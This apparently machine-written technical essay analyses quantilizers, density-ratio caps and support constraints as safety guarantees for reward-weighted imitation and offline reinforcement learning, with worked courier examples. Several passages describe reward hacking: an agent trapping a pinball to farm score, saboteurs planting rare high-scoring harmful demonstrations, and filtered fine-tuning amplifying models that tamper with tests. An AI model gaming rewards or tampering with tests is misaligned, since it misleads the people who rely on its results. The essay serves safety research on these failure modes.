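# Support constraints and density constraints as safety guarantees for reward-weighted imitation

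## What does a quantilizer guarantee, and why ask it of reward-weighted imitation?

Reward-weighted imitation trains an AI system to copy the recorded behaviour of people or other programs, giving more weight to records with higher scores. Plain copying reproduces the demonstrators' average performance, including their mediocre habits. A system that pursues a score without restraint tends to find ways of scoring that nobody wanted. A system that stays close to human behaviour but favours the better part of it might avoid both problems. Whether it is also as safe as human behaviour depends on what "close" means.

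### Demonstrations, scores and hidden costs

A demonstration records a situation, called a state in reinforcement learning, and what the demonstrator did in it, called an action. A policy gives each action a probability in each state. Demonstrators have a policy too, at least in the statistical sense that they take each action some fraction of the time in a given state. We write μ(a|s) for the probability that they take action a in state s, and π(a|s) for the same probability under the learned policy. Papers also call μ the behaviour policy or the base distribution.

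Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to learn from demonstrations, trains a neural network to make the demonstrator's action more probable in each state. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the learned policy π equals the demonstrator's policy μ. Reward-weighted imitation differs only in giving each example a weight. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, write the general objective as maximising the average of w(s,a) · log π(a|s) over the dataset, where w is the weight. Setting every weight to 1 gives behavioural cloning. In the best-known variants, the weight grows exponentially with the reward or with the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state.

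The reward is nearly always a proxy, a score that someone could write down or measure in place of what they wanted. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits true performance into an explicit reward, which the learner receives, and an implicit reward, which it does not. In one test case, the Atari game Video Pinball, the explicit reward is the in-game score, and the implicit reward is a penalty for time the ball spends trapped between two bumpers at the upper right. By nudging the table, a player can keep the ball bouncing there and scoring indefinitely, and a reinforcement learning agent trained on the score alone learned to do this. The implicit reward in this game is never positive, so its negative is a hidden cost, meaning a harm of zero or more that the proxy reward omits.

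Two comparisons between π and μ matter for hidden costs. The support of μ in a state is the set of actions the demonstrators take with positive probability, however small, and a support constraint requires π to stay inside that set. The density ratio π(a|s)/μ(a|s) is how many times more likely the learned policy is to take action a in state s than the demonstrators were. A policy can satisfy the support constraint and still have a density ratio of a thousand on some action.

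### The quantilizer and its bound

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in *Quantilizers*, a paper for a 2016 workshop on AI, ethics and society. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, the concern was that an agent might maximise a goal in which its designers left something out, such as a system that tries to win money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer optimises less hard. It starts with a trusted distribution over actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a human is to perform it. It then ranks the actions by expected score and chooses at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the single best.

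When the trusted distribution is the demonstrator policy μ, we build a q-quantilizer for a single state (dropping s from the notation) by going through the actions from highest proxy reward to lowest, adding up demonstrator probability until the total reaches q. Each action wholly inside this slice gets probability μ(a)/q. The action that straddles the edge gets the remaining probability, and every action below it gets zero. A 1-quantilizer is the demonstrator policy. As q shrinks towards zero, the quantilizer approaches the policy that always takes the highest-scoring action the demonstrators ever take.

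No action under this policy is more than 1/q times as likely as it was among the demonstrators. For actions wholly inside the slice this is immediate. The straddling action needs a moment's thought: the slice together with the whole of that action holds demonstrator probability of at least q, so the remainder it receives cannot exceed μ(a)/q. Carey proves this as a lemma, and the safety guarantee follows from it in one line. If π(a) ≤ μ(a)/q for every action, and the cost c(a) is never negative, then

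$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] \;=\; \sum_a \pi(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\mu(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[c].$$

The learned policy's expected cost is at most 1/q times the demonstrators'. A 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most ten times that of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most a hundred times.

The proof doesn't depend on ranking actions by score, so any policy whose density ratio is at most 1/q in every case has the same guarantee. Among these policies, the quantilizer gets the most proxy reward. We call this limit a density-ratio cap and write ρ = 1/q for its level. The cap is also necessary for the guarantee to hold for every possible cost, though showing this takes a separate argument.

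The proof also uses no information about c, so the inequality holds for every non-negative cost function, including those nobody has thought of. This makes quantilizers attractive for safety work, because a designer who could list the harmful actions would forbid them or subtract them from the reward, and would not need a quantilizer. The designer must still judge that the demonstrators' behaviour as a group, averaged over everything they do, carries little hidden cost. If the designer estimates this average cost as k and can tolerate an expected cost of r, setting q = k/r keeps the expected cost within r.

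### Where the guarantee can fail

That judgement can be wrong, and the mathematics does not correct it. If the demonstrators' expected cost is already high, a limit of ten times that cost gives little protection. A rare harm can make the expected cost high if it is severe enough. For example, an action with a cost of 1,000 that the demonstrators take once in a thousand times adds 1 to the expected cost. Carey formalises the requirement by calling demonstrations k-adequate when their expected implicit reward is at least −k. The idea is that a teacher may leave something out of the stated goal, but must then show it properly in the demonstrations.

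The guarantee also requires non-negative cost, a condition that is easier to overlook. Suppose the proxy reward omits benefits as well as harms. The demonstrators' hidden harms and benefits may then roughly cancel, so that their actions look harmless on average, while a policy that reweights those actions can keep the harms and drop the benefits. In Carey's version of Taylor's theorem, if no action has an implicit reward above c, the expected implicit reward of a q-quantilizer is at least −k/q − (1−q)c/q. With q = 0.1, each unit of possible hidden benefit adds nine units to the worst-case loss. Carey also shows that only exact imitation keeps any guarantee when the implicit reward is unbounded in both directions. When losses are bounded but gains are not, either plain imitation or plain optimisation offers a better guarantee than a quantilizer does.

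MIRI reported a related weakness from Taylor's own analysis, that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. This might be true of human actions with large, complicated downstream effects. The guarantee is better suited to tasks of limited scope, where most of the demonstrators' actions are roughly neutral apart from the score and the main concern is occasional harm.

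### A three-action example

In a simple example with one state and three actions, the demonstrators take action A with probability 0.899, for a proxy reward of 0. They take B with probability 0.1, for a reward of 1, and C with probability 0.001, for a reward of 5. The demonstrators could be couriers scored on speed, where A is the usual route, B is a quicker one, and C is a dash through a construction site. Only C has a hidden cost, which is 1, so expected cost equals the probability of taking C. The demonstrators' expected cost is 0.001 and their average proxy reward is 0.105.

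A 0.1-quantilizer starts with the action that has the highest proxy reward, which is C. C takes up 0.001 of the available 0.1, so it gets probability 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. B is next. Its demonstrator probability is 0.1, but only 0.099 is left, so B is the straddling action and gets the remaining probability of 0.99. A gets none. The average proxy reward rises to 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.04, about ten times the demonstrators' average. Expected cost rises to 0.01, exactly ten times theirs. The bound is tight here because all of the cost comes from C, whose probability the quantilizer raises by the maximum factor of ten.

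Other values of q show how the exchange goes:

| q | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C (= expected cost) | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the demonstrators) | 0.899 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.798 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.04 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Lowering q from 1 to 0.1 increases reward substantially, and nearly all of the gain comes from B, which is harmless. Lowering q further to 0.01 adds only 0.36, all of it from C. At q = 0.001 the quantilizer always takes C, which is within the demonstrators' support, but its expected cost is a thousand times theirs.

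The guarantee limits the harm but doesn't ensure that the extra proxy reward is worth the added risk. Suppose each occurrence of the harm is as bad as losing h units of proxy reward. The 0.1-quantilizer then nets 1.04 − 0.01h, while the demonstrators net 0.105 − 0.001h, so the quantilizer does better only if h is below about 104. If C kills someone, imitation is the better policy. The quantilizer's designer knows in advance that the multiplier is ten and can weigh that against the worst harm they think plausible.

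### Why demonstrations contain rare bad actions

The example matters in practice because a collection of human behaviour big enough to train a network will contain many mistakes. Most mistakes score badly, so reward weighting makes them less likely, which is part of what makes the method useful. The troublesome ones are those that the proxy reward does not penalise, or scores highly.

Lucky shortcuts belong to that group. A pinball player who happens to trap the ball between the bumpers leaves a record with an excellent score, and a method that weights by score will treat it as one of the best games in the set. A high score can even be some reason to be suspicious of a rare action. If there were a harmless way to earn a reward of 5, experienced demonstrators would probably use it more than once in a thousand tries. If they rarely use it, the action may be difficult or newly discovered, or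 most of them may know a reason to avoid it that the score doesn't reflect.

Harmful actions that are rare but score well can also come from sabotage. A saboteur who can contribute demonstrations would want the action to be rare so that reviewers miss it, and to score well so that reward weighting makes it common. A reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen records of the state in the example has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing C.

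A density-ratio cap addresses all of these in the same way, because it limits how far training can amplify any action, regardless of how the action got into the data. The quantilizer has a cap of 1/q by construction. It is a form of reward-weighted imitation that gives demonstrations in the top slice a weight of 1/q and all others a weight of 0. Carey trained quantilizers in essentially this way, by cloning only the best-scoring demonstrations. The smoother exponential weights in common use also give undemonstrated actions no probability in the ideal solution, because those actions appear in no training example. But nobody chose those weights to enforce a cap of 1/q, and how far they amplify a rare action depends on how they are computed.

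So the question for reward-weighted imitation is whether staying within the demonstrators' support is enough to keep expected harm within a fixed multiple of their own, or whether that requires a limit on the density ratio, and if so, which limit. We would also need to check whether an answer for one ideal decision holds for long tasks, imperfectly trained networks and incorrect rewards.

### Two meanings of "density constraint"

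The most relevant literature on this question is on offline reinforcement learning, which studies learning from a fixed dataset with no further trial and error, but it uses the term "constraint" in a different sense. The main difficulty in offline reinforcement learning is that a learner's estimates of how good an action is become unreliable for actions missing from the data, so an optimiser drifts towards whichever of them it overrates. Constraints on the learned policy were designed to address this problem, not to protect against harms hidden in the data.

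In this setting, a "density constraint" usually limits an average. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an upper limit on a divergence between the two policies, such as KL divergence, total variation or Fisher divergence. KL divergence, the most common choice, is the average of log(π(a)/μ(a)) over the actions that the learned policy takes. Han and colleagues use the term "density regularization" and place the classic reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression methods under its KL form. Definitions of "support" also vary. In *ReFORM* (2026), an offline method that keeps its policy on the support by construction, the support is every action with positive demonstrator probability, whereas Mao and colleagues include only actions whose probability is above a threshold.

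The field's criticism of density constraints also reflects its aim of outperforming the demonstrators. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial and review, considers demonstrators who act uniformly at random. In that case, a KL limit stops the learner from concentrating on the best action, while a support constraint lets it choose that action every time. Mao and colleagues prove that under a KL or total-variation limit the learner's return can exceed the demonstrators' only by a bounded amount, and they count this as a drawback. But a safety guarantee needs the right limit on how far the policy can move away from the demonstrators.

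It is therefore safest to use "density constraint" for any limit on the density ratio, average or maximum, and "density-ratio cap" for a limit on the maximum alone. A policy can meet a strict limit on the average and still have a large maximum. Suppose a policy gives the costly action C a probability of 0.02 and otherwise keeps the demonstrators' proportions. Its KL divergence from the demonstrators is about 0.04, far below the 0.1-quantilizer's 2.29, but it takes C twice as often as the quantilizer does.

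An average limit does give a guarantee when the hidden cost cannot exceed a known size. If the proxy's error always lies within an interval of width M, an inequality in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) limits the change in expected error between two policies to M√(KL/2). The change is at most M times the total variation distance between the policies, and Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance by √(KL/2). With M = 1 and a KL divergence of 0.04, expected cost may rise by up to 0.14, which is 140 times what the demonstrators incur. The quantilizer's bound is a multiple of the demonstrators' own cost, and it holds even if there is no limit on the cost of a single action.

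## How does reward weighting change the probability of a rare action?

Reward-weighted imitation multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescales the results to add up to one. An action that the demonstrators never take therefore keeps a probability of zero, but one they take once in a thousand times can become the usual choice if its score is high enough. Researchers have derived this formula in two ways.

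### Where the exponential weight comes from

In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) developed a method for robot arms to learn motor commands from experience. They treated each command as a separate decision with an immediate reward. Their method is a form of expectation-maximisation, which improves a quantity that is hard to maximise directly by repeatedly maximising a lower bound on it.

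Suppose recorded action i has a positive score u_i. The aim is to make high-scoring actions probable, so the quantity to maximise is the sum of π(a_i|s_i)·u_i. Give each record a share w_i, with the shares adding up to one. Jensen's inequality then gives

$$\log \sum_i \pi(a_i|s_i)\,u_i \;\ge\; \sum_i w_i \,\log \frac{\pi(a_i|s_i)\,u_i}{w_i}.$$

The two sides are equal at the current policy when each share w_i is proportional to π(a_i|s_i)·u_i. If the records came from that policy, how often each action occurs already reflects the policy's probabilities, so the share reduces to u_i divided by the total score. With the shares fixed, only the sum of w_i · log π(a_i|s_i) on the right-hand side depends on the new policy, and maximising that sum is weighted imitation.

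The scores have to be positive, and Peters and Schaal's rewards were not, so they used an exponential, u = τ·exp(−τr), where r is a cost and 1/τ acts as the temperature β. Their algorithm also resets 1/τ in every round to the weighted average of the recorded costs, so the temperature falls as the robot improves. In a small test problem, this made learning about four times faster. The derivation does not limit how far the new policy may move from the old one.

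In *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) derived nearly the same rule from such a limit. They wanted the policy π that improves most on μ. The improvement equals the advantage of π's actions, averaged over the states π visits. Since a learner with a fixed dataset doesn't know which states π will visit, they used the states in the data instead. This is reasonable only while π stays close to μ, so they limited the average KL divergence to δ.

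For a single state, the problem is to maximise the sum of π(a)A(a), where A(a) is the advantage, subject to a KL divergence of at most δ and probabilities that add up to one. The Lagrangian puts a price on each condition, β for the KL limit and ν for the total probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_a \pi(a)A(a) + \beta\Big(\delta - \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}\Big) + \nu\Big(1-\sum_a \pi(a)\Big).$$

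At the optimum, the derivative with respect to each π(a) is zero:

$$A(a) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)} - \beta - \nu = 0.$$

Solving for the logarithm gives A(a)/β minus a constant that is the same for every action. The constant only rescales the distribution, so

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\mu(a)\,\exp(A(a)/\beta)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b \mu(b)\,\exp(A(b)/\beta).$$

The temperature β therefore sets how heavily the policy is penalized for moving away from the demonstrators. Peng and colleagues keep β fixed rather than adjusting it to meet a chosen δ. If a designer does the same, how far the policy moves will depend on the rewards.

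### From the formula to a trained network

The formula describes an ideal policy, and training has to find a network π_θ that resembles it. Peng and colleagues minimise the KL divergence from π* to π_θ, averaged over the states in the data. The only part that depends on the network is the average of −log π_θ(a|s) under π*. Writing π* as μ·exp(A/β)/Z turns this into an average under μ, which the dataset supplies directly. The objective becomes

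$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{data}}\big[\exp(A(s,a)/\beta)\,\log \pi_\theta(a|s)\big].$$

This is weighted behavioural cloning with w = exp(A/β). It omits the factor 1/Z(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so the omission changes how much each state counts in training but not the best action distribution within any state.

Weighting by reward and weighting by advantage also give the same π* within a state, because using advantages in place of returns (the total reward that follows an action) subtracts the same number from every action's score. The subtraction does matter for a network that can't fit every state exactly. Without it, states where every action scores well get very large weights, and the other states have little effect on training. Peng and colleagues found that removing the subtraction noticeably hurt performance.

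### Why rarity gives little protection

Dividing π* by μ gives the density ratio:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\mu(a)} = \frac{\exp(A(a)/\beta)}{Z}.$$

If μ(a) is zero, π*(a) is zero too, since no finite weight can raise it (real networks give such actions some probability anyway).

For an action with positive probability, the ratio depends on its score and on Z. Its own rarity enters only through its small contribution to Z. A comparison of two actions removes Z altogether:

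$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\mu(a)}{\mu(b)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{A(a)-A(b)}{\beta}\Big).$$

An action ten times as rare as another needs only β·ln 10, or about 2.3β, more reward to become equally likely. One a thousand times as rare needs about 6.9β more. Each further factor of ten in rarity raises the required difference in reward by the same amount, so a rare action with a much higher reward quickly becomes more likely than a common one as β falls.

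In the earlier courier example, the rewards for A, B and C (the dash through the construction site) are 0, 1 and 5, which give weights of 1, 2.72 and 148.4 at β = 1. Multiplying these weights by the demonstrators' probabilities gives 0.899, 0.272 and 0.148, which add up to Z = 1.319. After division by Z, C has a probability of 0.112, up from 0.001 for the demonstrators.

| Temperature β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C (= expected cost) | Average proxy reward |
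|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 0.899 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.105 |
| 10 | 0.889 | 0.109 | 0.0016 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.835 | 0.153 | 0.011 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.681 | 0.206 | 0.112 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.931 | 4.69 |

C becomes more likely than A when the temperature β falls below about 0.74. As β falls from 1 to 0.5, the probability of B, the harmless improvement, drops from 0.206 to 0.031, because the increase in C's probability reduces B's as well as A's.

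The 0.1-quantilizer earns a higher average proxy reward than the β = 1 policy (1.04 against 0.77) and has a lower expected cost (0.01 against 0.112). The β = 1 policy takes A, which the quantilizer never takes, two-thirds of the time, and gets nearly three-quarters of its reward from C. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers its expected cost to roughly the quantilizer's level but reduces its reward to 0.21.

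The exponential policy gets the most reward for a given KL divergence. At β = 1, its divergence is 0.49, compared with 2.29 for the quantilizer. The quantilizer gets the most reward for a given cap on the density ratio, and the cost guarantee relies on that cap.

### A cap that depends on the range of rewards

Exponential weights do imply a cap if the proxy reward has a limited range. Suppose the lowest and highest rewards in a state differ by at most R. Z is an average of exp(r/β) under the demonstrators, so it can't be smaller than exp(r_min/β). Therefore

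$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\mu(a)} = \frac{\exp(r(a)/\beta)}{Z} \;\le\; \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(a)-r_{\min}}{\beta}\Big) \;\le\; \exp(R/\beta).$$

The quantilizer's proof then applies with ρ = exp(R/β), so expected cost is at most ρ times the demonstrators' expected cost. With R = 1, ρ is about 2.7 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 0.5, 22,026 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05. At β = 0.05, if the demonstrators take an action once in 485 million times, and it scores 1 while every other action scores 0, the learned policy would choose it half the time. Peng and colleagues set β to 0.05 in all their experiments, though they also capped the weights.

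Narrowing the reward's range doesn't help by itself, because only R/β matters. Dividing every reward by five has the same effect as multiplying the temperature β by five. If a designer then lowers β fivefold to recover the lost performance, the result is the original policy.

The bound is close to equality when almost all of the demonstrators' actions have the lowest reward and a very rare one has the highest, which is the lucky-shortcut case. For the couriers at β = 1, the bound is 148 and the actual ratio for C is 112. The training weights give a slightly tighter limit when they use advantages. Advantages average zero under the demonstrators, so Z is at least 1 by Jensen's inequality, and no action's density ratio exceeds exp(A(a)/β), which is 134 for C.

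A designer could choose the temperature β to cap how much any action's probability can grow. A cap of a factor of ten requires β of at least R/ln 10, which is 0.43 for R = 1 and 2.17 for the couriers, whose rewards span 5. At 2.17, the couriers' average reward is 0.20, less than a fifth of the 0.1-quantilizer's under the same cap, because a temperature high enough to limit C's probability barely favours B over A.

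### Lucky outcomes and states seen once

So far each action has had one known score, but real data usually record the return from a single attempt, which may have been lucky. Weighted imitation then averages exp(return/β) over the attempts at an action, which differs from taking the exponential of the average return. Suppose one action always returns 4, while another returns 0 or 6 with equal probability, for an average of 3. At β = 1, the safe action's weight is 55, while the risky action's average weight is (1 + 403)/2 = 202. Reward weighting therefore multiplies the risky action's probability by a factor 3.7 times as large as the safe action's, even though its average return is lower.

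Peters and Schaal assumed that an increasing transformation of the reward would not change the best policy. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) showed that it can, and used the return itself as the weight in its analysis. Peng and colleagues reduce the noise in their return estimates by basing them partly on a learned value function. The cap of exp(R/β) still holds for noisy returns if R covers the full range of recorded returns, not just the range of their averages.

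*Q-Value Weighted Regression* (Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues, 2021) proves that if each state in the data has only one recorded action, advantage-weighted regression reduces to plain cloning. With no other action to compare, any positive weight gives the same policy, which takes the recorded action with certainty. This condition is common in practice. For example, a robot's camera almost never produces exactly the same image twice.

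They demonstrated the problem with a game in which the player has five moves to turn zeros into ones in a string of bits. Advantage-weighted regression began to deteriorate at eight bits, and at 20 to 30 bits it struggled to flip even one. Their method, which uses a learned value estimate to compare several possible actions in each state, still worked at 30 bits.

For a rare harmful action, this means the temperature can become irrelevant. If a state has only one record and that record shows C, a network that memorises its data will always take C there, however high β is. A network that treats similar states alike will follow the formula more closely, because it pools the records of many couriers in nearly the same situation.

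### Repeated rounds

Developers often run the method in rounds. They train a policy, collect new data with it, and reweight those data. For one decision with fixed rewards, the effect is easy to calculate. If every round uses temperature β and starts from the last policy, each multiplies the odds by the same exponential factor, and after k rounds

$$\pi_k(a) \;\propto\; \mu(a)\,\exp(k\,r(a)/\beta).$$

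Running k rounds at temperature β has the same effect as running one round at β/k. For the couriers, one round at β = 10 raises C only from 0.001 to 0.0016, but ten such rounds, equivalent to one at β = 1, raise it to 0.112, and twenty raise it to 0.931. In longer tasks, the advantages change as the policy does, so the exponent becomes a sum of different terms, but the factors from each round still multiply.

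Caps compound in the same way. At β = 10, each round can make any courier action at most 1.65 times as likely as it was in the previous round, but over 20 rounds the limit grows to 1.65^20, or about 22,000. Quantilizers also compound. Applying a 0.1-quantilizer to the output of a 0.1-quantilizer gives a 0.01-quantilizer, which takes C a tenth of the time, and after a third application the policy takes C every time. To preserve the cost guarantee, a designer has to measure the density ratio against the original demonstrators in every round.

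If weights grow more slowly than an exponential, a rare action with a high reward still comes to dominate, but it takes longer. Štrupl and colleagues studied weights equal to the return, which must be positive. Their update multiplies an action's probability by its expected return and divides by the average return in that state. They proved that if every action starts with positive probability, repeated updates converge to an optimal policy, assuming exact policies and values. Adding 1 to the couriers' rewards gives weights of 1, 2 and 6. The probability of C then rises to 0.005 after one round, 0.65 after five and 0.998 after ten. Actions the demonstrators never take stay at zero probability, and the process approaches the best-scoring action in the support.

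### How developers use reward weighting now

Exponential weights became standard in offline reinforcement learning. Han and colleagues group several methods that use them under KL regularisation, including advantage-weighted actor-critic (AWAC) and critic-regularised regression (CRR), both from 2020, and implicit Q-learning (IQL), from 2021. These methods differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage. AWAC, for example, replaces recorded returns with a learned estimate of each action's value.

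Language-model developers more often use a cruder weight, keeping the good examples and discarding the others. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as the predominant approach to supervised fine-tuning, the further training of a model on selected examples. They show that when reward is sparse it maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective. One short derivation uses the fact that x is never less than 1 + log x. With x as the density ratio and a reward G of 0 or 1,

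$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G] = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\frac{\pi}{\mu}\,G\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\Big(1+\log\frac{\pi}{\mu}\Big)G\Big].$$

Filtered fine-tuning maximises the log-likelihood of the successful examples, which is the part of the right-hand side that depends on π. The bound is exact when π equals μ and loosens as density ratios move away from one. Qin and Springenberg's variant reweights the examples to tighten the bound, and a model trained with it scored 66.7 per cent on the 2024 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition.

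*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives the ideal result of filtering as a distribution proportional to the original distribution, μ, times the reward. With a pass-or-fail reward, this is μ restricted to responses that pass. If a fraction p of responses to a prompt pass, each of those becomes 1/p times as likely, so expected hidden cost on that prompt is at most 1/p times what it was. This factor is largest on the hardest prompts, where p is smallest. Suppose a model passes the tests for a programming task in 1 per cent of attempts, and half of those passes come from tampering with the tests. Ideal filtering would raise tampering from 0.5 per cent of attempts to 50 per cent.

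A second round with the same pass mark would change nothing in the ideal case, because every response already passes. A percentile cutoff that is recalculated each round keeps narrowing the distribution. Keeping the best 30 per cent in each of five rounds leaves the best 0.24 per cent of the original distribution, with density ratios of up to about 410.

*$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, a 2025 paper by Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at Physical Intelligence, introduced RECAP, a related method for training robots. A value network predicts how many steps remain until the robot succeeds. Recorded actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold get a "positive" label, and the others get a "negative" one. The policy trains on all the data with the label as an extra input, and it always receives the positive label when the robot runs. By Bayes' rule, the ideal policy is the data policy restricted to positive actions,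 and its density ratio for those actions is one divided by the fraction of actions in that state that are positive.

This would be a quantilizer if the threshold marked the same fraction in every state, but thresholds usually apply to a whole task or dataset. In its comparison with RECAP, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) labels frames as positive if their advantage is above the dataset's 70th percentile. About 30 per cent of frames qualify overall, which suggests a ratio of 3.3, but in a state where only C is above the threshold, the ratio for C is 1,000.

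Selection can change behaviour quickly. Amin and colleagues set up a shirt-folding task in a way that often made the initial policy fail. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no new demonstrations or human corrections, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time. On another laundry task, advantage-weighted regression with the same data succeeded reasonably often but produced a slower robot than their method did. They also avoided a common way of strengthening the label's effect at run time, because it can "drive the action distribution to the corners of its support" and make the robot move aggressively.

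To prevent drift, they restart training from the same pre-trained network in each round. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, does the same during its fine-tuning rounds. In both cases, the dataset carries over between rounds and accumulates attempts by earlier versions of the policy, so μ no longer represents the original demonstrators alone. Keeping old data slows the change, as Peng and colleagues observed with larger stores of past experience, but may not slow it much. If the couriers' second round at β = 1 uses equal parts of original demonstrations and first-round data, C still reaches 0.87, compared with 0.93 without the original data.

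Rounds can also be very short. *SOP* (2026), a system for training robots while they work, applies RECAP across several tasks and publishes new network parameters every 25 training steps. The robots collecting the next data are already running a reweighted policy, so the threshold used in any one update doesn't measure how far the policy has moved from the original demonstrators' behavior.

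## What does a support constraint rule out, and what does it still allow?

Researchers introduced support constraints to stop a learner from picking untried actions whose value it overrates, and they do that well. They protect much less against hidden harms, because even an action the demonstrators took one time in a thousand is inside the support.

### Why learners overrate actions missing from the data

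Many offline methods learn a Q-function, Q(s,a), which estimates the total reward that follows if the learner takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. Q-learning trains this estimate by bootstrapping, which means using the estimate for the next step as part of the training target for the current one. For a recorded step from s to s′ with reward r, the target is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

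where the discount factor γ is slightly below one and makes later rewards count for less.

The maximum covers all possible actions, including those absent from the data. A neural network estimates values for these actions too, but no training example corrects them. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the maximum selects the high ones. Suppose a state has 100 untried actions that are all worth 0, and the errors in their estimates are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average. If this happens in every state and γ is 0.99, the errors add up to about 250, because each target also contains the error from the next step.

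In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the effect with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They trained a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on recordings of an expert policy. Its value estimates became enormous while its actual returns were negative, and more data did not help. A learner that could act would try the overrated action, get a poor reward and lower its estimate, but an offline learner never gets that correction.

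Excluding unseen actions from the maximum fixes this. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The In-Sample Softmax for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested the idea in a small grid of four rooms, where they knew exactly which actions the data contained. They deliberately started every value estimate too high. Ordinary Q-learning performed poorly and sometimes failed completely when the data lacked many actions. Their support-constrained method found the same policy as an oracle that removed every unseen action from the maximum.

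### What counts as support

*Supported Trust Region Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the strict definition, which forbids only actions that the demonstrators never take. Any policy with a finite KL divergence from the demonstrators satisfies it, since giving positive probability to an action they never take makes the divergence infinite. Xiao and colleagues allow the same actions, and their policy makes π(a|s) proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ) among them, where τ is a temperature. The demonstrators' probabilities therefore affect the policy only by determining which actions are allowed.

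Other papers require an action to be reasonably common. In BEAR, Kumar and colleagues consider policies with π(a|s) = 0 whenever μ(a|s) is below a threshold ε. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presents SPOT, which allows only actions with μ(a|s) above ε. The two definitions differ when μ(a|s) is exactly ε, and the BEAR paper words the condition both ways. This rarely matters, but in the courier example the demonstrators take B, the harmless quicker route, with probability 0.1. At ε = 0.1, the first definition permits B, while the second permits only A, the usual route.

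The algorithms enforce looser conditions than these definitions. BEAR compares samples from the two policies using maximum mean discrepancy, which only approximates a support constraint. Wu and colleagues would like the chosen action to pass the threshold in every state but consider that impractical, so they require only that the average of log μ over the states in the data exceed a limit.

A limit on the average log μ can still allow a policy to take rare actions often. Suppose there are 100 states like the couriers', and a policy takes A in 97 of them and C, the dash through the construction site, in the other three. Its actions have an average log μ of −0.31. The demonstrators' average is −0.33, because they take B fairly often. A limit set at the demonstrators' average would therefore accept this policy, although it takes C 30 times as often as they do.

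### From support to cloning with one parameter

Han and colleagues put the strict support constraint, the KL constraint and something close to cloning on a single scale. They choose the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Q(a)] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log \pi(a)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log \mu(a)].$$

The α term rewards spreading probability over many actions, and α acts as the temperature. The λ term rewards choosing actions that were common among the demonstrators. Setting the derivative for each action to zero, as in the earlier derivation of the exponential weight, gives

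$$\pi_\lambda(a) \;\propto\; \exp(Q(a)/\alpha)\;\mu(a)^{\lambda/\alpha}.$$

When λ equals α, the two logarithms combine into α times the KL divergence, giving the exponential reweighting of μ described earlier. When λ is zero, μ disappears and the policy is Xiao and colleagues' softmax. On its own, this formula would give positive probability even to undemonstrated actions. The training procedure excludes them because it only raises the probability of recorded actions.

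That procedure is weighted imitation with weight exp(A/α)·μ^(λ/α − 1), where A is the advantage. At λ = 0, the second factor is 1/μ, which cancels the effect of how often each action occurs. If we use the couriers' rewards of 0, 1 and 5 in place of advantages and set α = 1, each record of C gets about 133,000 times the weight of a record of A. The difference in reward accounts for a factor of 148, and C's rarity accounts for the other factor of about 900.

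The table shows the resulting policies. The third column repeats the calculation for demonstrators who take C one time in a million, with A making up the difference.

| λ (with α = 1) | Probability of C if μ(C) = 0.001 | Probability of C if μ(C) = 0.000001 | Average proxy reward if μ(C) = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (support constraint) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 4.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.076 | 3.74 |
| 1 (KL constraint) | 0.11 | 0.00013 | 0.77 |
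| 2 (towards cloning) | 0.0002 | below 0.000000001 | 0.03 |

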